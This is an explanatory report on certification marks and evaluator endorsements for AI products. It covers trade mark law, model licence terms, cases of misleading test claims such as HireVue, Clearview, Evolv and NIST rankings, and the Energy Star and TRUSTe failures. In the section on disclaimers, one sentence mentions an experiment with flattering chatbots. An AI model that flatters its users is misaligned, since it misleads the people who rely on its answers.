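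The UK has similar certification marks. Under the *Trade Marks Act 1994*, the regulations of use must also cover any fees and the procedure for resolving disputes. Schedule 2 to the Act opens the regulations to public inspection, so a developer refused the label can compare the decision with the rules.

Under both systems, an owner can lose the mark if it starts supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies, or uses the mark in a misleading way. An EU owner can also lose it for failing to take "reasonable steps" against misuse, and a UK owner for failing to "secure the observance of" its regulations. On the wording alone, a UK owner could lose the mark even after trying hard to enforce those regulations. An EU company sued for infringement can raise the owner's failures in a counterclaim, so an owner that has ignored misuse for years risks losing the mark if it sues.

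### Naming an evaluator without its permission

None of these rights lets an owner forbid every mention of its name. US courts allow "nominative" use, in which someone uses a mark to refer to the owner's product or service. The leading case for certification marks is the Second Circuit's *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016). The consortium, known as ISC2, is a non-profit that certifies information security professionals under the mark CISSP. Security University prepares students for the CISSP exam.

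Both sides agreed that Security University could use "CISSP" to say what its classes were for, and that its certified instructors could call themselves certified if they followed ISC2's rules. They disagreed over advertisements from 2010 to 2012 that called one instructor, Clement Dupuis, a "Master CISSP" or "CISSP Master". ISC2 thought this suggested a higher grade of certification, which did not exist. When it objected, the company's founder replied that Dupuis was a master "according to the dictionary" because he was a male teacher. ISC2 sued in August 2010.

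The trial court sided with Security University because nobody would think that ISC2 was running the classes. The Second Circuit set that ruling aside in May 2016. It held that confusion about sponsorship, affiliation or approval counts, not only confusion about who is selling, and that someone with a genuine certificate can still infringe the mark. It cited the trade mark board's refusal to register "Darjeeling Nouveau" for tea made entirely from certified Darjeeling, because buyers might connect the new name with the old mark. A vendor that calls its product "Ostrey-Tested WardNote" would run a similar risk, even if Ostrey Labs had tested every part of it.

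The court then explained how to judge nominative use. A trial court must go through its usual eight factors for likely confusion, including the strength of the mark, evidence of actual confusion, bad faith and the sophistication of buyers. It must also consider three more:

- whether the user needs the mark to describe both the owner's product or service and its own;
- whether it uses only as much of the mark as it needs, without undue size, emphasis or repetition;
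- whether it does anything to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses it, or misstates their true relationship.

Suppose the vendor writes on its product page, once and in ordinary type: "WardNote is built on Tern-2 version 2.1, a model tested by Ostrey Labs. Ostrey Labs has not tested WardNote." The vendor cannot say who tested the model without naming Ostrey Labs. It uses no logo and states the relationship accurately. Its case is weaker on whether it needs to use the mark at all, because a court might decide that it can describe WardNote without mentioning the test. Most of the factors still favour the vendor, and Ostrey Labs' consent is not one of them. Ostrey Labs may object because it dislikes medical uses or thinks the fine-tuning has ruined the model, but its objection does not make the sentence confusing.

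The same words in a banner beside the Ostrey logo, without the second sentence, would be much harder to defend. A disclaimer in small print may not be enough. Several of Security University's advertisements stated that ISC2 did not endorse the classes, but the Second Circuit still sent the case back to the trial court, without deciding whether the advertisements infringed the mark.

The answer also depends on where the owner sues. The Third Circuit treats nominative fair use as a full defence, which can succeed even if some buyers are confused. The Ninth Circuit uses a three-part test in place of its usual factors. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), the Second Circuit's approach differs from the three already used by other appeals courts.

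A vendor that builds a labelled component into its product may have another argument for using the label. In 1924 the US Supreme Court considered a company that bought a rival's face powder, added a binder and sold it as compacts. The court allowed the company to name the powder as an ingredient if it properly informed the public. The Ninth Circuit applied this principle to certification marks in *Bluetooth SIG Inc. v. FCA US LLC* (2022). FCA's cars contained audio units that had qualified under the Bluetooth scheme, and FCA used the Bluetooth marks without taking the further steps to qualify the cars. The court held that the "first sale" rule, which limits an owner's control over a product after its sale, can cover a component built into something new. It left the trial court to decide whether FCA had disclosed enough.

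This argument may not help the vendor of WardNote much, because it rents access to Tern-2 and has not bought a copy. The EU version of the rule also refers to goods. Article 15 lets the owner object when someone has changed or impaired them, and fine-tuning changes the model. In a US lawsuit over customised trainers, reported by The Fashion Law, Nike argued that the Bluetooth ruling covers incorporated products but not altered ones, which courts should judge by their "material differences" from the original. An AI scheme owner could make the same argument, though it is not a ruling.

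European law treats truthful mentions similarly, but with a simpler rule. Article 14 lets anyone use a mark to refer to the owner's goods or services, provided the use follows honest commercial practices.

### Could the owner shut out rivals or silence critics?

A scheme owner with this much control could abuse it. Security University accused ISC2 of doing so and countersued under antitrust law. The US ban on discriminatory refusal and EUIPO's rule against regulations that discriminate between companies without objective criteria give some protection. But the US ban protects only companies that meet the standard, so an owner could write a standard that suits one developer's models and apply it consistently to everyone. Cancellation is also a blunt remedy, because it destroys the registration without giving the rejected company a certificate. A quick appeal to someone who took no part in the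 decision would help the company more.

Critics have a good legal position. A researcher who writes that Tern-2 failed in a hospital despite its label is using the label's name to talk about the label, and nobody will think the scheme owner approved the article. But proving this in court is expensive. ISC2 and Security University had been in court for almost six years when the Second Circuit sent them back to start again on the main question. A post on Eric Goldman's blog criticised the decision for making it harder for truthful users of a mark to get the certainty and cheap resolutions they need. A small vendor or an academic who receives a lawyer's letter may delete an accurate sentence to avoid the expense.

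The scheme owner can remove much of this fear by publishing a list of things anyone may say without permission. Its licences should also not stop label holders from criticising the scheme or publishing their full results. Both steps take little money or effort, and the owner gives up only the power to suppress true statements, which it has no good reason to keep.

### What the licence should contain

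The owner can enforce the trade mark against people who have no licence, and the licence sets out what label holders must do. Under Article 25 of the EU regulation, the owner can also use its trade mark rights against a licensee that breaks the terms on duration, the form of the mark, the goods or services covered, territory or quality. For other breaches, it may have only a contract claim. The licence itself should therefore state the version number and end date as limits on its scope and duration.

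A licence for the invented label might include these terms:

> 1. The holder may show the seal only with the words "Tern-2 version 2.1: tested for invented facts in English summaries" and a link to the scope statement. It may not alter the seal or combine it with another name or logo.
> 2. This licence covers only version 2.1 and ends on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the scope statement provides for it. The holder may not transfer the label to another version, product or company.
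> 3. The holder will report any change listed in the scope statement before making it. The scheme owner may inspect the relevant records and test the live service without notice.
> 4. The holder may let a reseller or white-label vendor refer to the label only under a written contract that contains these terms and lets the scheme owner enforce them.
> 5. The scheme owner may suspend the label immediately if it has good reason to think that the product no longer meets the standard or that the holder has broken these terms. The holder may appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.
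> 6. After suspension, withdrawal or expiry, the holder will remove the seal from websites and online listings within two working days and from all other material within 30 days. It will tell its resellers on the first day.
> 7. Nothing in this licence prevents anyone from making a truthful statement about the test in plain text, or from criticising the scheme.

The ban on combinations in the first term follows ISC2's rules, which forbid certified people to combine its logo with other words or images. Without such a rule, a vendor can create its own "Master CISSP" and defend the name by arguing over dictionary definitions. The second term addresses the toothpaste problem, in which a label licensed for one product ends up on another.

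The fourth is the hardest to enforce. The developer must put the terms in its contract with the cloud company, which must put them in its contract with the vendor. If either contract omits them, the vendor isn't bound. Energy Star partly avoids this problem by having retailers sign agreements directly with the EPA. An AI scheme owner could do the same with the few large cloud companies that host most models, and rely on the certification mark against everyone else.

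The deadlines in the sixth are a matter of judgement. Two working days is generous for a web page, which a company can edit in minutes, but printed brochures and tender documents already sent to buyers take longer to replace. Suspended labels need the same deadlines as withdrawn ones, because a buyer who signs a contract during the suspension relies on the seal just as much.

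## Preventing false impressions of an evaluator's endorsement

The licence drafted above leaves everyone free to make truthful statements about a test, but these can still mislead. When the clinic reads "Tested by Ostrey Labs", it learns that a test took place, but not what the test measured or found, or what Ostrey Labs thinks of the product. The clinic will probably assume the result was good, since companies rarely advertise bad ones.

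Vendors can strengthen the impression that an evaluator endorses their product without writing anything false. An evaluator's logo beside a claim looks like a signature. Vendors can also quote the favourable part of a finding and leave out its limits. Naming a government body lends authority even if the body only wrote the test method. The following disputes involve most of these techniques. In each, the evaluator, or the organisation whose name the company used, saw the work differently from how the advertising described it.

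### HireVue and the ORCAA audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to assess job candidates, partly through recorded video interviews. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of it. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored candidates' interview answers and game performance on eight traits, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. Employers interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

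The auditors interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and read HireVue's documents on how it tests its models. Their first finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They also wrote that their review was not a comprehensive audit, that it left out assessments custom-built for a client, and that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. They relied on HireVue's account of which fixes it had made.

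In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the first finding with one change, replacing "the" with "[HireVue]". This made a sentence about the ready-made assessments seem to cover all of the company's assessments. The release mentioned that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case", a description ORCAA had carefully avoided.

*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposted a critique by Alex Engler, an AI governance researcher. Engler argued that the partial quotation suggested a general finding of no bias, although the audit had left out the job performance predictions that critics had attacked. He couldn't quote the report in reply because he had to agree not to share it before he could download it.

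In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue said in its defence that it had made the report public and that the release named the specific scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to look at a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most HireVue candidates go through. That may be so, but ORCAA's report describes the choice differently, saying that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions. O'Neil told The Markup she could not comment, so the public never heard whether the auditor thought the release was fair.

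ORCAA made some of this easier by using the phrase "work as advertised", which is easy to quote as a slogan, and putting its limits on a different page of the report. In the closing section, ORCAA also credits HireVue for volunteering and treats the audit as evidence that the company cares about fairness. An evaluator that doesn't want to appear to endorse a client should leave out such praise.

### Clearview AI and the ACLU's name

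In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition software by comparing photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members to arrest photographs. The ACLU never tested Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs collected from the web.

The following year, a three-person panel tested Clearview using what it called the same basic methodology. *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) describes searching for 834 federal and state legislators among Clearview's 2.8 billion images. The panel looked at the two top-ranked matches for each legislator, found no mistakes and rated Clearview "100% accurate". It also reported consistent accuracy across all racial and demographic groups, but gave no figures for any group.

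The two tests measured different errors. Few members of Congress have an arrest photograph, so the right answer in the ACLU's test was almost always "no match", and the test counted false alarms. Legislators' photographs are widely available online, so Clearview's test mainly measured whether the software could find people who were already in its database. ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product* raises the question of what happens when the police search for someone who isn't in the database, which Clearview's test can't answer.

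Clearview's website nevertheless stated that independent experts had rated it 100% accurate "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology". The ACLU complained and accused the company of "manufacturing endorsements". Haskins and Mac reported for BuzzFeed News that Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its site on 28 January 2020. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, defended the test as harder than the ACLU's because the database was over 100,000 times larger. More strangers' faces do create more chances of a wrong match, but his defense doesn't answer the ACLU's question about people who aren't in the database.

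Clearview's claim would have been unfair even if the company had copied the ACLU's method faithfully. The ACLU opposes police use of face recognition however accurate it is, so using its name in a sales pitch to police departments suggested an approval it would never give. After removing the name, Clearview still claimed that the panel had "reviewed and certified" its software. The panel had only run a test, and a face recognition researcher told Haskins and Mac that none of its members seemed to have experience in the field.

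### Evolv and its testers

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In February 2024 it answered its critics with a list of outside tests. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv listed Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the testers that it said had found the scanner highly effective at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC discovered that the NPSA doesn't do this kind of testing.

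Evolv then corrected the release. The new version, Evolv (2024), states that Metrix NDT, a company Evolv had commissioned, "tested and validated" the scanner against NPSA standards. Metrix, which had run the tests, also objected. It told the BBC that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system" and that judging the results was outside its remit.

The scanner had no standard to meet. NPSA's *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* explains how to run the tests but sets no pass mark, so a scanner could complete them even if it missed every gun. Buyers must decide whether the results are good enough for their site. Another scanner maker, Thruvision, worded this properly. Its *UK Government National Protective Security Authority ("NPSA") testing update* (2025), about a similar NPSA method, tells investors that the testing "is not pass/fail" in the same sentence as the favourable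 result.

The dispute over Evolv's American test was about what the public could read. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that NCS4 gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3 in its public report, but 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives in a private one. The scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The private report recommended "full transparency to potential customers". It became public only because IPVM, a security technology research firm, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

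The same request produced drafts in which an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete passages about knives. NCS4 replied that this was how it collected feedback and that Evolv could not edit the report directly. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* also accuses NCS4 and Evolv of hiding that Evolv had paid for the test. Evolv answered that every company pays to take part, that it did not change the results, and that serious prospective customers could ask for the full report. Evolv had told the BBC that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but the BBC published the score and the miss rate without naming the types of knife, and NCS4 could have done the same.

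In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv and settled the case on the same day. The allegations the FTC announced were mainly about exaggerated detection claims, not implied endorsement, but its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) also bars Evolv from misleading anyone, "expressly or by implication", about "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

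Evolv was more careful on a later page, which lists the Metrix test separately as one the company commissioned and explains who can see each report. But Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* still describes a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons".

### Rankings from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs a series of face recognition tests, and vendors like to advertise their rank. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. Developers may use their results as they like, provided they add a link to the test and a fixed sentence stating that the results are not an endorsement of any system,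 product, service or company. NIST has since renamed the programme but says the procedures for taking part are unchanged.

The vendor Innovatrics prints the sentence below its announcement of a global top-ten ranking. Even with the sentence, a vendor's claim can go well beyond what NIST measured. ROC (2025) wrote that its results "confirm ROC's role as a strategic provider", but the tests measure how accurately software matches faces, not how good a company is as a supplier. The tested software also doesn't have to be on sale. Paravision (2025) advertised a top-five rank for an "upcoming" version, which was different from the product customers could buy at the time.

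A rank also reflects only the errors used to calculate it. In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing*, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) describe an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC. It found the right person more than 98% of the time in some NIST tests, but in others its false match rate for Black men was over three times the rate for white men at various settings. Both writers work for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, but the figures come from NIST.

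Because NIST publishes its test results, outsiders can check vendors' advertising against them. IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* quotes the FTC's complaint, which used NIST's data to show that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best as of December 2023. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that an older IntelliVision algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test. The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. Vendors can often choose a table in which they rank well, so a quoted rank needs the name of the test, the category and the date.

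### What the law forbids

In the United States, the broadest rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value* quotes the FTC's policy that if reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways, the seller is liable if either meaning is false. "Tested by Ostrey Labs" is such a claim if many buyers read it as "passed by Ostrey Labs". The law also protects organizations that buy products, as it did Evolv's school customers.

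The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements. They define an endorsement as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings or experiences of someone other than the advertiser. The word "findings" covers a quoted test result, even if the evaluator never meant to endorse anything. An advertiser may not take an endorsement out of context or reword it in a way that distorts the endorser's view. In one of the Guides' examples, a drug company pays for a study by an outside organisation and advertises the findings. The company should disclose the payment even though the outside organisation designed and ran the study. The same reasoning would apply to an AI vendor that pays its evaluator. The Guides are not binding on their own, so the FTC still has to prove deception under section 5.

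The FTC also has an impersonation rule, in force since April 2024. Besides impostors, it covers anyone who materially misrepresents that a government body or a business, including a non-profit, has endorsed or sponsored them. A violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000, so the rule is a greater threat to a vendor than the Guides. Its definition of government lists federal, state, local and tribal bodies, so the FTC might have to challenge a false claim about a British agency such as the NPSA under section 5 instead.

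Evaluators and competitors can sue for themselves under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. The section covers false association, which is confusion about whether someone sponsors or approves a product, and an evaluator can use it to protect even an unregistered name. It also covers false advertising. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that a competitor who shows that a claim is literally false doesn't have to prove that it deceived anyone. If the claim is only misleading, the competitor typically needs a consumer survey. A vendor that falsely writes "approved by Ostrey Labs" is therefore much easier to sue than one that writes "tested by Ostrey Labs" in large letters and lets buyers infer approval.

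EU consumer law makes the same distinction. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including displaying a quality mark without authorisation and claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't. The second ban also covers traders that have a genuine approval but break its terms. For the listed practices, the regulator doesn't need to show that the claim influenced anyone. A misleading "tested by" claim isn't on the list, so the regulator must show that it is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect what they buy. A further directive, which member states must apply from 27 September 2026, adds to the list sustainability labels that are based on neither a certification scheme nor a public authority. Its definition includes labels about social characteristics, so the ban could arguably apply to a home-made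 "ethical AI" seal.

The UK has kept the same two bans, which have been part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

These European and British lists protect consumers, and a clinic buying software is not a consumer. Separate rules against misleading advertising cover sales to businesses, but these do not include a list of banned practices. If the vendor of WardNote told a British clinic that Ostrey Labs had approved its product, the case against the vendor would rest on these weaker rules and on Ostrey Labs' own trade mark rights.

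### What evaluators write and sign

Evaluators try to prevent disputes over implied endorsement with disclaimers. In 2024 the British government's AI testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, gave a scientific reason for such a disclaimer. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states that the science is "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. The same post says that independent tests can verify companies' claims and support public confidence, a statement that will be more useful for marketing than the disclaimer.

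Commercial laboratories write more defensively. The first page of National Technical Systems' *Test Report ETR-PR162132* (2025) warns readers not to rely on the report as an endorsement or certification, and notes that the client selected the products tested and approved the test specifications or procedures. This helps anyone who opens the report, but a buyer who sees only an advertisement won't see the warning. NIST avoids this problem by requiring vendors to include a disclaimer wherever they use the results. The same requirement would also suit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre.

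The contract also determines who can publish the full result. Two agreements from late 2026 give evaluators unusual access to AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

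| Evaluation | Who publishes | What the tested company can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST, every result | Withdraw only before NIST receives the software |
| ORCAA's audit of HireVue | HireVue, to readers who agree not to share the report | Decide how readers get the report |
| NCS4's test of Evolv | NCS4 published one report and kept another private | Suggest changes to the draft; show the full report to customers on request |
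| METR at Anthropic | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The two 2026 agreements are much better than HireVue's terms because the evaluators can publish for themselves. Their weakness is that reports can be delayed. If OpenAI named its assessors when it released a model, but their report was still delayed, buyers would have the names without the findings until the report came out. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR, so a reader who sees one of their names in an announcement should not assume that they could have objected as freely as METR.

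Embedded evaluators also risk a new kind of implied endorsement. People may take an evaluator's presence inside a company as approval of whatever the company releases, including models the evaluator never examined. Each report should therefore name the models and questions the evaluator covered, and each company announcement that mentions the evaluator should link to the report.

### Do disclaimers correct the impression?

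The evidence on disclaimers is discouraging. According to a note in the Endorsement Guides, the FTC tested advertisements containing customer testimonials. Some carried a clear and prominent "results not typical" disclaimer, and others carried a stronger warning that only a few people had had these experiences and that the reader was unlikely to have similar results. Neither did enough to stop people from thinking the experiences were representative. Warnings also did little to change behaviour in the experiment on flattering chatbots.

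These studies did not involve procurement staff reading test results, and professional buyers may take more notice of a disclaimer. But the studies suggest that a disclaimer works badly when it contradicts the claim beside it. In "Ostrey Labs' results confirm WardNote's quality. This is not an endorsement", the two sentences conflict, and the first is more pleasant to believe. Changing the claim should work better than adding a disclaimer. The limits should be in the same sentence as the result, so that nobody can quote the result alone without visibly cutting the sentence.

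### A rule for quoting results

The evaluator should write the quotable sentence itself, since the company will quote something in any case. Ostrey Labs could put these terms in its contract with the developer of Tern-2:

> The company may use this text without asking, provided it is complete and unchanged: "In August 2026 Ostrey Labs found invented facts in 2.8% of Tern-2 version 2.1's summaries of English news and business documents. Ostrey Labs does not approve or recommend products." The text appears in ordinary type, without Ostrey Labs' logo, and links to the full report, which anyone may read and share without signing anything. If the company paid for the test, it says so beside the text. The company will send any other wording for advertisements to Ostrey Labs three working days before using it. Ostrey Labs may object only if the wording is false or misleading. "Approved", "certified",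 "validated" and "endorsed" are always misleading. Ostrey Labs publishes the report whatever the result. The company has ten working days to point out factual errors and confidential details, but may not change the findings. The report marks each redaction and gives the reason. The company may not advertise the test until Ostrey Labs has published the report. Ostrey Labs may correct any public statement about its work, in public and at once, and may quote the report to do so. No confidentiality clause limits this right, except for the redacted details.

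Like the licence, the second term leaves journalists and researchers free to describe the test as they wish, because it binds only the developer and any company that accepts the same terms. The ban on "certified" applies to Ostrey Labs' test, not to the scheme owner's label, which has its own licence.

The third and sixth terms would have changed the HireVue dispute most. Critics could have quoted ORCAA's limits, and O'Neil could have said whether she agreed with the press release. The fifth term addresses the Evolv case, where the poor score for knives stayed in a private report. It will also put off some customers, because a developer that expects a bad result may choose an evaluator that lets it withhold the report. Ostrey Labs would then lose the fee. A scheme owner can remove that incentive by accepting tests only from evaluators that use these terms.

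The right to correct is also the only one of these terms that helps against a vendor that never signed a contract. Ostrey Labs can post "We have not tested WardNote" on its own website without any agreement with WardNote's maker. Metrix disowned the word "validated" in two sentences to a reporter. But Metrix was contradicting a paying customer, and an evaluator that depends on a few large developers for its income may prefer to keep quiet. Such an evaluator should therefore announce in advance that it corrects every misleading claim it learns of, so that a correction looks routine rather than like an attack on one client.

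## Checking applicants before granting the label

A strict licence and careful wording achieve little if the scheme owner grants the label to a product that failed the test or was never tested. Buyers can detect a forged label by checking the public register, but a label obtained by deceiving the scheme owner is listed there as genuine. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began testing whether a dishonest company could get the Energy Star label this way.

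### Twenty products that did not exist

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test that ran from June 2009 to March 2010. Investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone number. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme phoned or visited them, and in two cases nobody looked at the website before approving the company.

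A company only had to become a partner to get the logo files. The programme's rules said that a company should have access to the label only after it had qualified a product, but the invented firms received their passwords for the files before they had qualified any. A dishonest company could then have printed the label on any product without qualifying it.

The investigators then submitted 20 invented products, all of which met the efficiency requirements on paper. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Officials questioned a dehumidifier that was claimed to be 20% more efficient than any similar approved product, but they accepted an email from the manufacturer confirming its own figure. They asked nothing about a heat pump with a similar claim.

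The best-known product was a gas-powered alarm clock, described in the application as a clock radio about the size of a small generator that was "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The online form checked energy figures automatically and alerted staff only to unusual ones. The clock's figures were plausible, and EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star also approved a room air cleaner after 11 days, although the picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

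Real companies then tried to buy from two of the invented firms. One firm received requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter from companies that had found it on the Energy Star website. Many of the products would also have qualified their buyers for tax credits or state rebates.

### Which checks stopped the fakes

GAO reports the results product by product. Sorting them by whether the programme required verification by a third party gives a clearer picture:

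| Outside verification | Approved | Rejected | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | 14 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Required | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The four products in the bottom row show why officials need to check that products meet the programme's requirements. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, the programme's designated testing body, had tested a ventilating fan. Officials asked the institute, learned that it had not done so, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked the required certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner needed a safety file number from Underwriters Laboratories, but the investigators left that field blank. When officials asked about it, the investigators emailed that the product met the standard, and Energy Star approved it without contacting the laboratory.

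The remaining product, a string of decorative lights, came with false test results from an invented laboratory. This is the closest parallel to an AI vendor that submits a report from an evaluator that doesn't exist. It was also the one submission Energy Star never answered, so nobody knows whether the false results would have been accepted.

These numbers don't measure how often fake applications succeed in general. GAO chose the 20 products, partly to include some with potential safeguards, and only four required outside verification. It also did not test any controls that apply after a product goes on sale, including the product tests and complaints from competitors that Energy Star officials cited in the programme's defence. GAO replied that a scheme should stop fraud before it puts buyers at risk. Officials also thought the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter applicants,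 but GAO found that the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code and that the partnership agreement did not mention the law.

### Energy Star after the sting

The EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) had already agreed in September 2009 to require tests in accredited laboratories, so the sting was not the only reason for the reform. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the system that took effect on 1 January 2011, under which a manufacturer's own word is no longer enough to get the label. A laboratory tests the product, and a separate certification body decides from the results whether it qualifies. Both must be accredited, and the EPA must recognise both of them and the accreditation body.

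The programme introduced these checks quickly. By May 2011 it had received certified data on about 10,000 new products, and by August it had recognised more than 350 laboratories and certification bodies. But some partners told GAO that the new tests made the programme more expensive, and some manufacturers were considering reducing their participation. Partners also complained that the EPA could, without any independent review, take away a label they needed in many markets. GAO recommended that the EPA assess whether such a review was needed, and the EPA neither agreed nor disagreed.

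GAO based this follow-up on documents and interviews, including a sample of 23 manufacturers that was too small to represent the rest. It did not submit new fake products, so it can't show whether the alarm clock would be certified under the new rules. Some mistakes still get through. The programme has a written procedure for products certified in error, and it continues to disqualify others after testing products already on sale.

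The certification rules are still in force in late 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), and ENERGY STAR lists more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories. But under an agreement of 3 March 2026, the DOE became the lead agency and began to take over the partnership agreements, trade marks and databases (DOE, 2026). EPA's *ENERGY STAR* status page gives July 2027 as the completion date. Some existing agreements are with the EPA alone and will need changing. Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, quotes an efficiency advocate who thinks the DOE's record with a similar partnership shows it can run the programme.

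The EPA has not worked on updating Energy Star's product requirements since early 2025, when news emerged that it planned to eliminate the programme. This weakens the label even if every certification body does its job, because more ordinary products pass an old threshold as the market improves. The EPA once estimated that more than 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet a specification from 2008, compared with 21% for its replacement. AI models improve much faster than dishwashers, so an AI scheme owner should set a date for reviewing the pass mark as well as an end date for each label.

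### When the issuer fails

Energy Star, a public programme, trusted its applicants too much. Private scheme owners have a further reason to be lenient, because the companies they assess usually pay them.

TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, promised to review every holder once a year. FTC's *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014) alleges that from June 1997 to January 2013 TRUSTe failed to conduct these reviews for almost 1,000 companies. The announcement of the final order, FTC (2015), refers to more than 1,000 missed reviews between 2006 and 2013. The FTC doesn't explain the difference. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting how, or how often, it reviews companies. In a response reported by IAPP, its chief executive, Chris Babel, wrote that the company took its role very seriously.

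The FTC also objected to a sentence that TRUSTe had written for its customers. Until July 2008, TRUSTe required them to state in their privacy policies that it was a non-profit. It then became a for-profit company and asked them to update the sentence, but for five years it kept recertifying some that hadn't done so. The FTC's majority charged TRUSTe with giving these companies the means to deceive the public. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen disagreed because the sentence was true when TRUSTe supplied it and TRUSTe had told its customers about the change. In her view, TRUSTe had at most aided its customers' deception. The majority answered that TRUSTe could have refused to recertify anyone who left the sentence in. An AI scheme owner should follow the majority's view and check at each renewal that label holders have replaced any outdated text it gave them.

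Five years before the FTC acted, Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, had measured whether TRUSTe's seal was worth anything to a visitor. Adverse selection means that the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. An untrustworthy website gains more from a seal than one people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, untrustworthy sites will seek it out. Edelman shows that a seal is good news about a site only if

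P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

in other words, only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe certification were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of those without it. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so the inequality fails. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman allowed for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

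The certified group also grew worse over time. None of TRUSTe's first 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, not only the popular sites. Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behavior, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when he measured them. His explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites that joined later could profit from it while the public was slow to notice.

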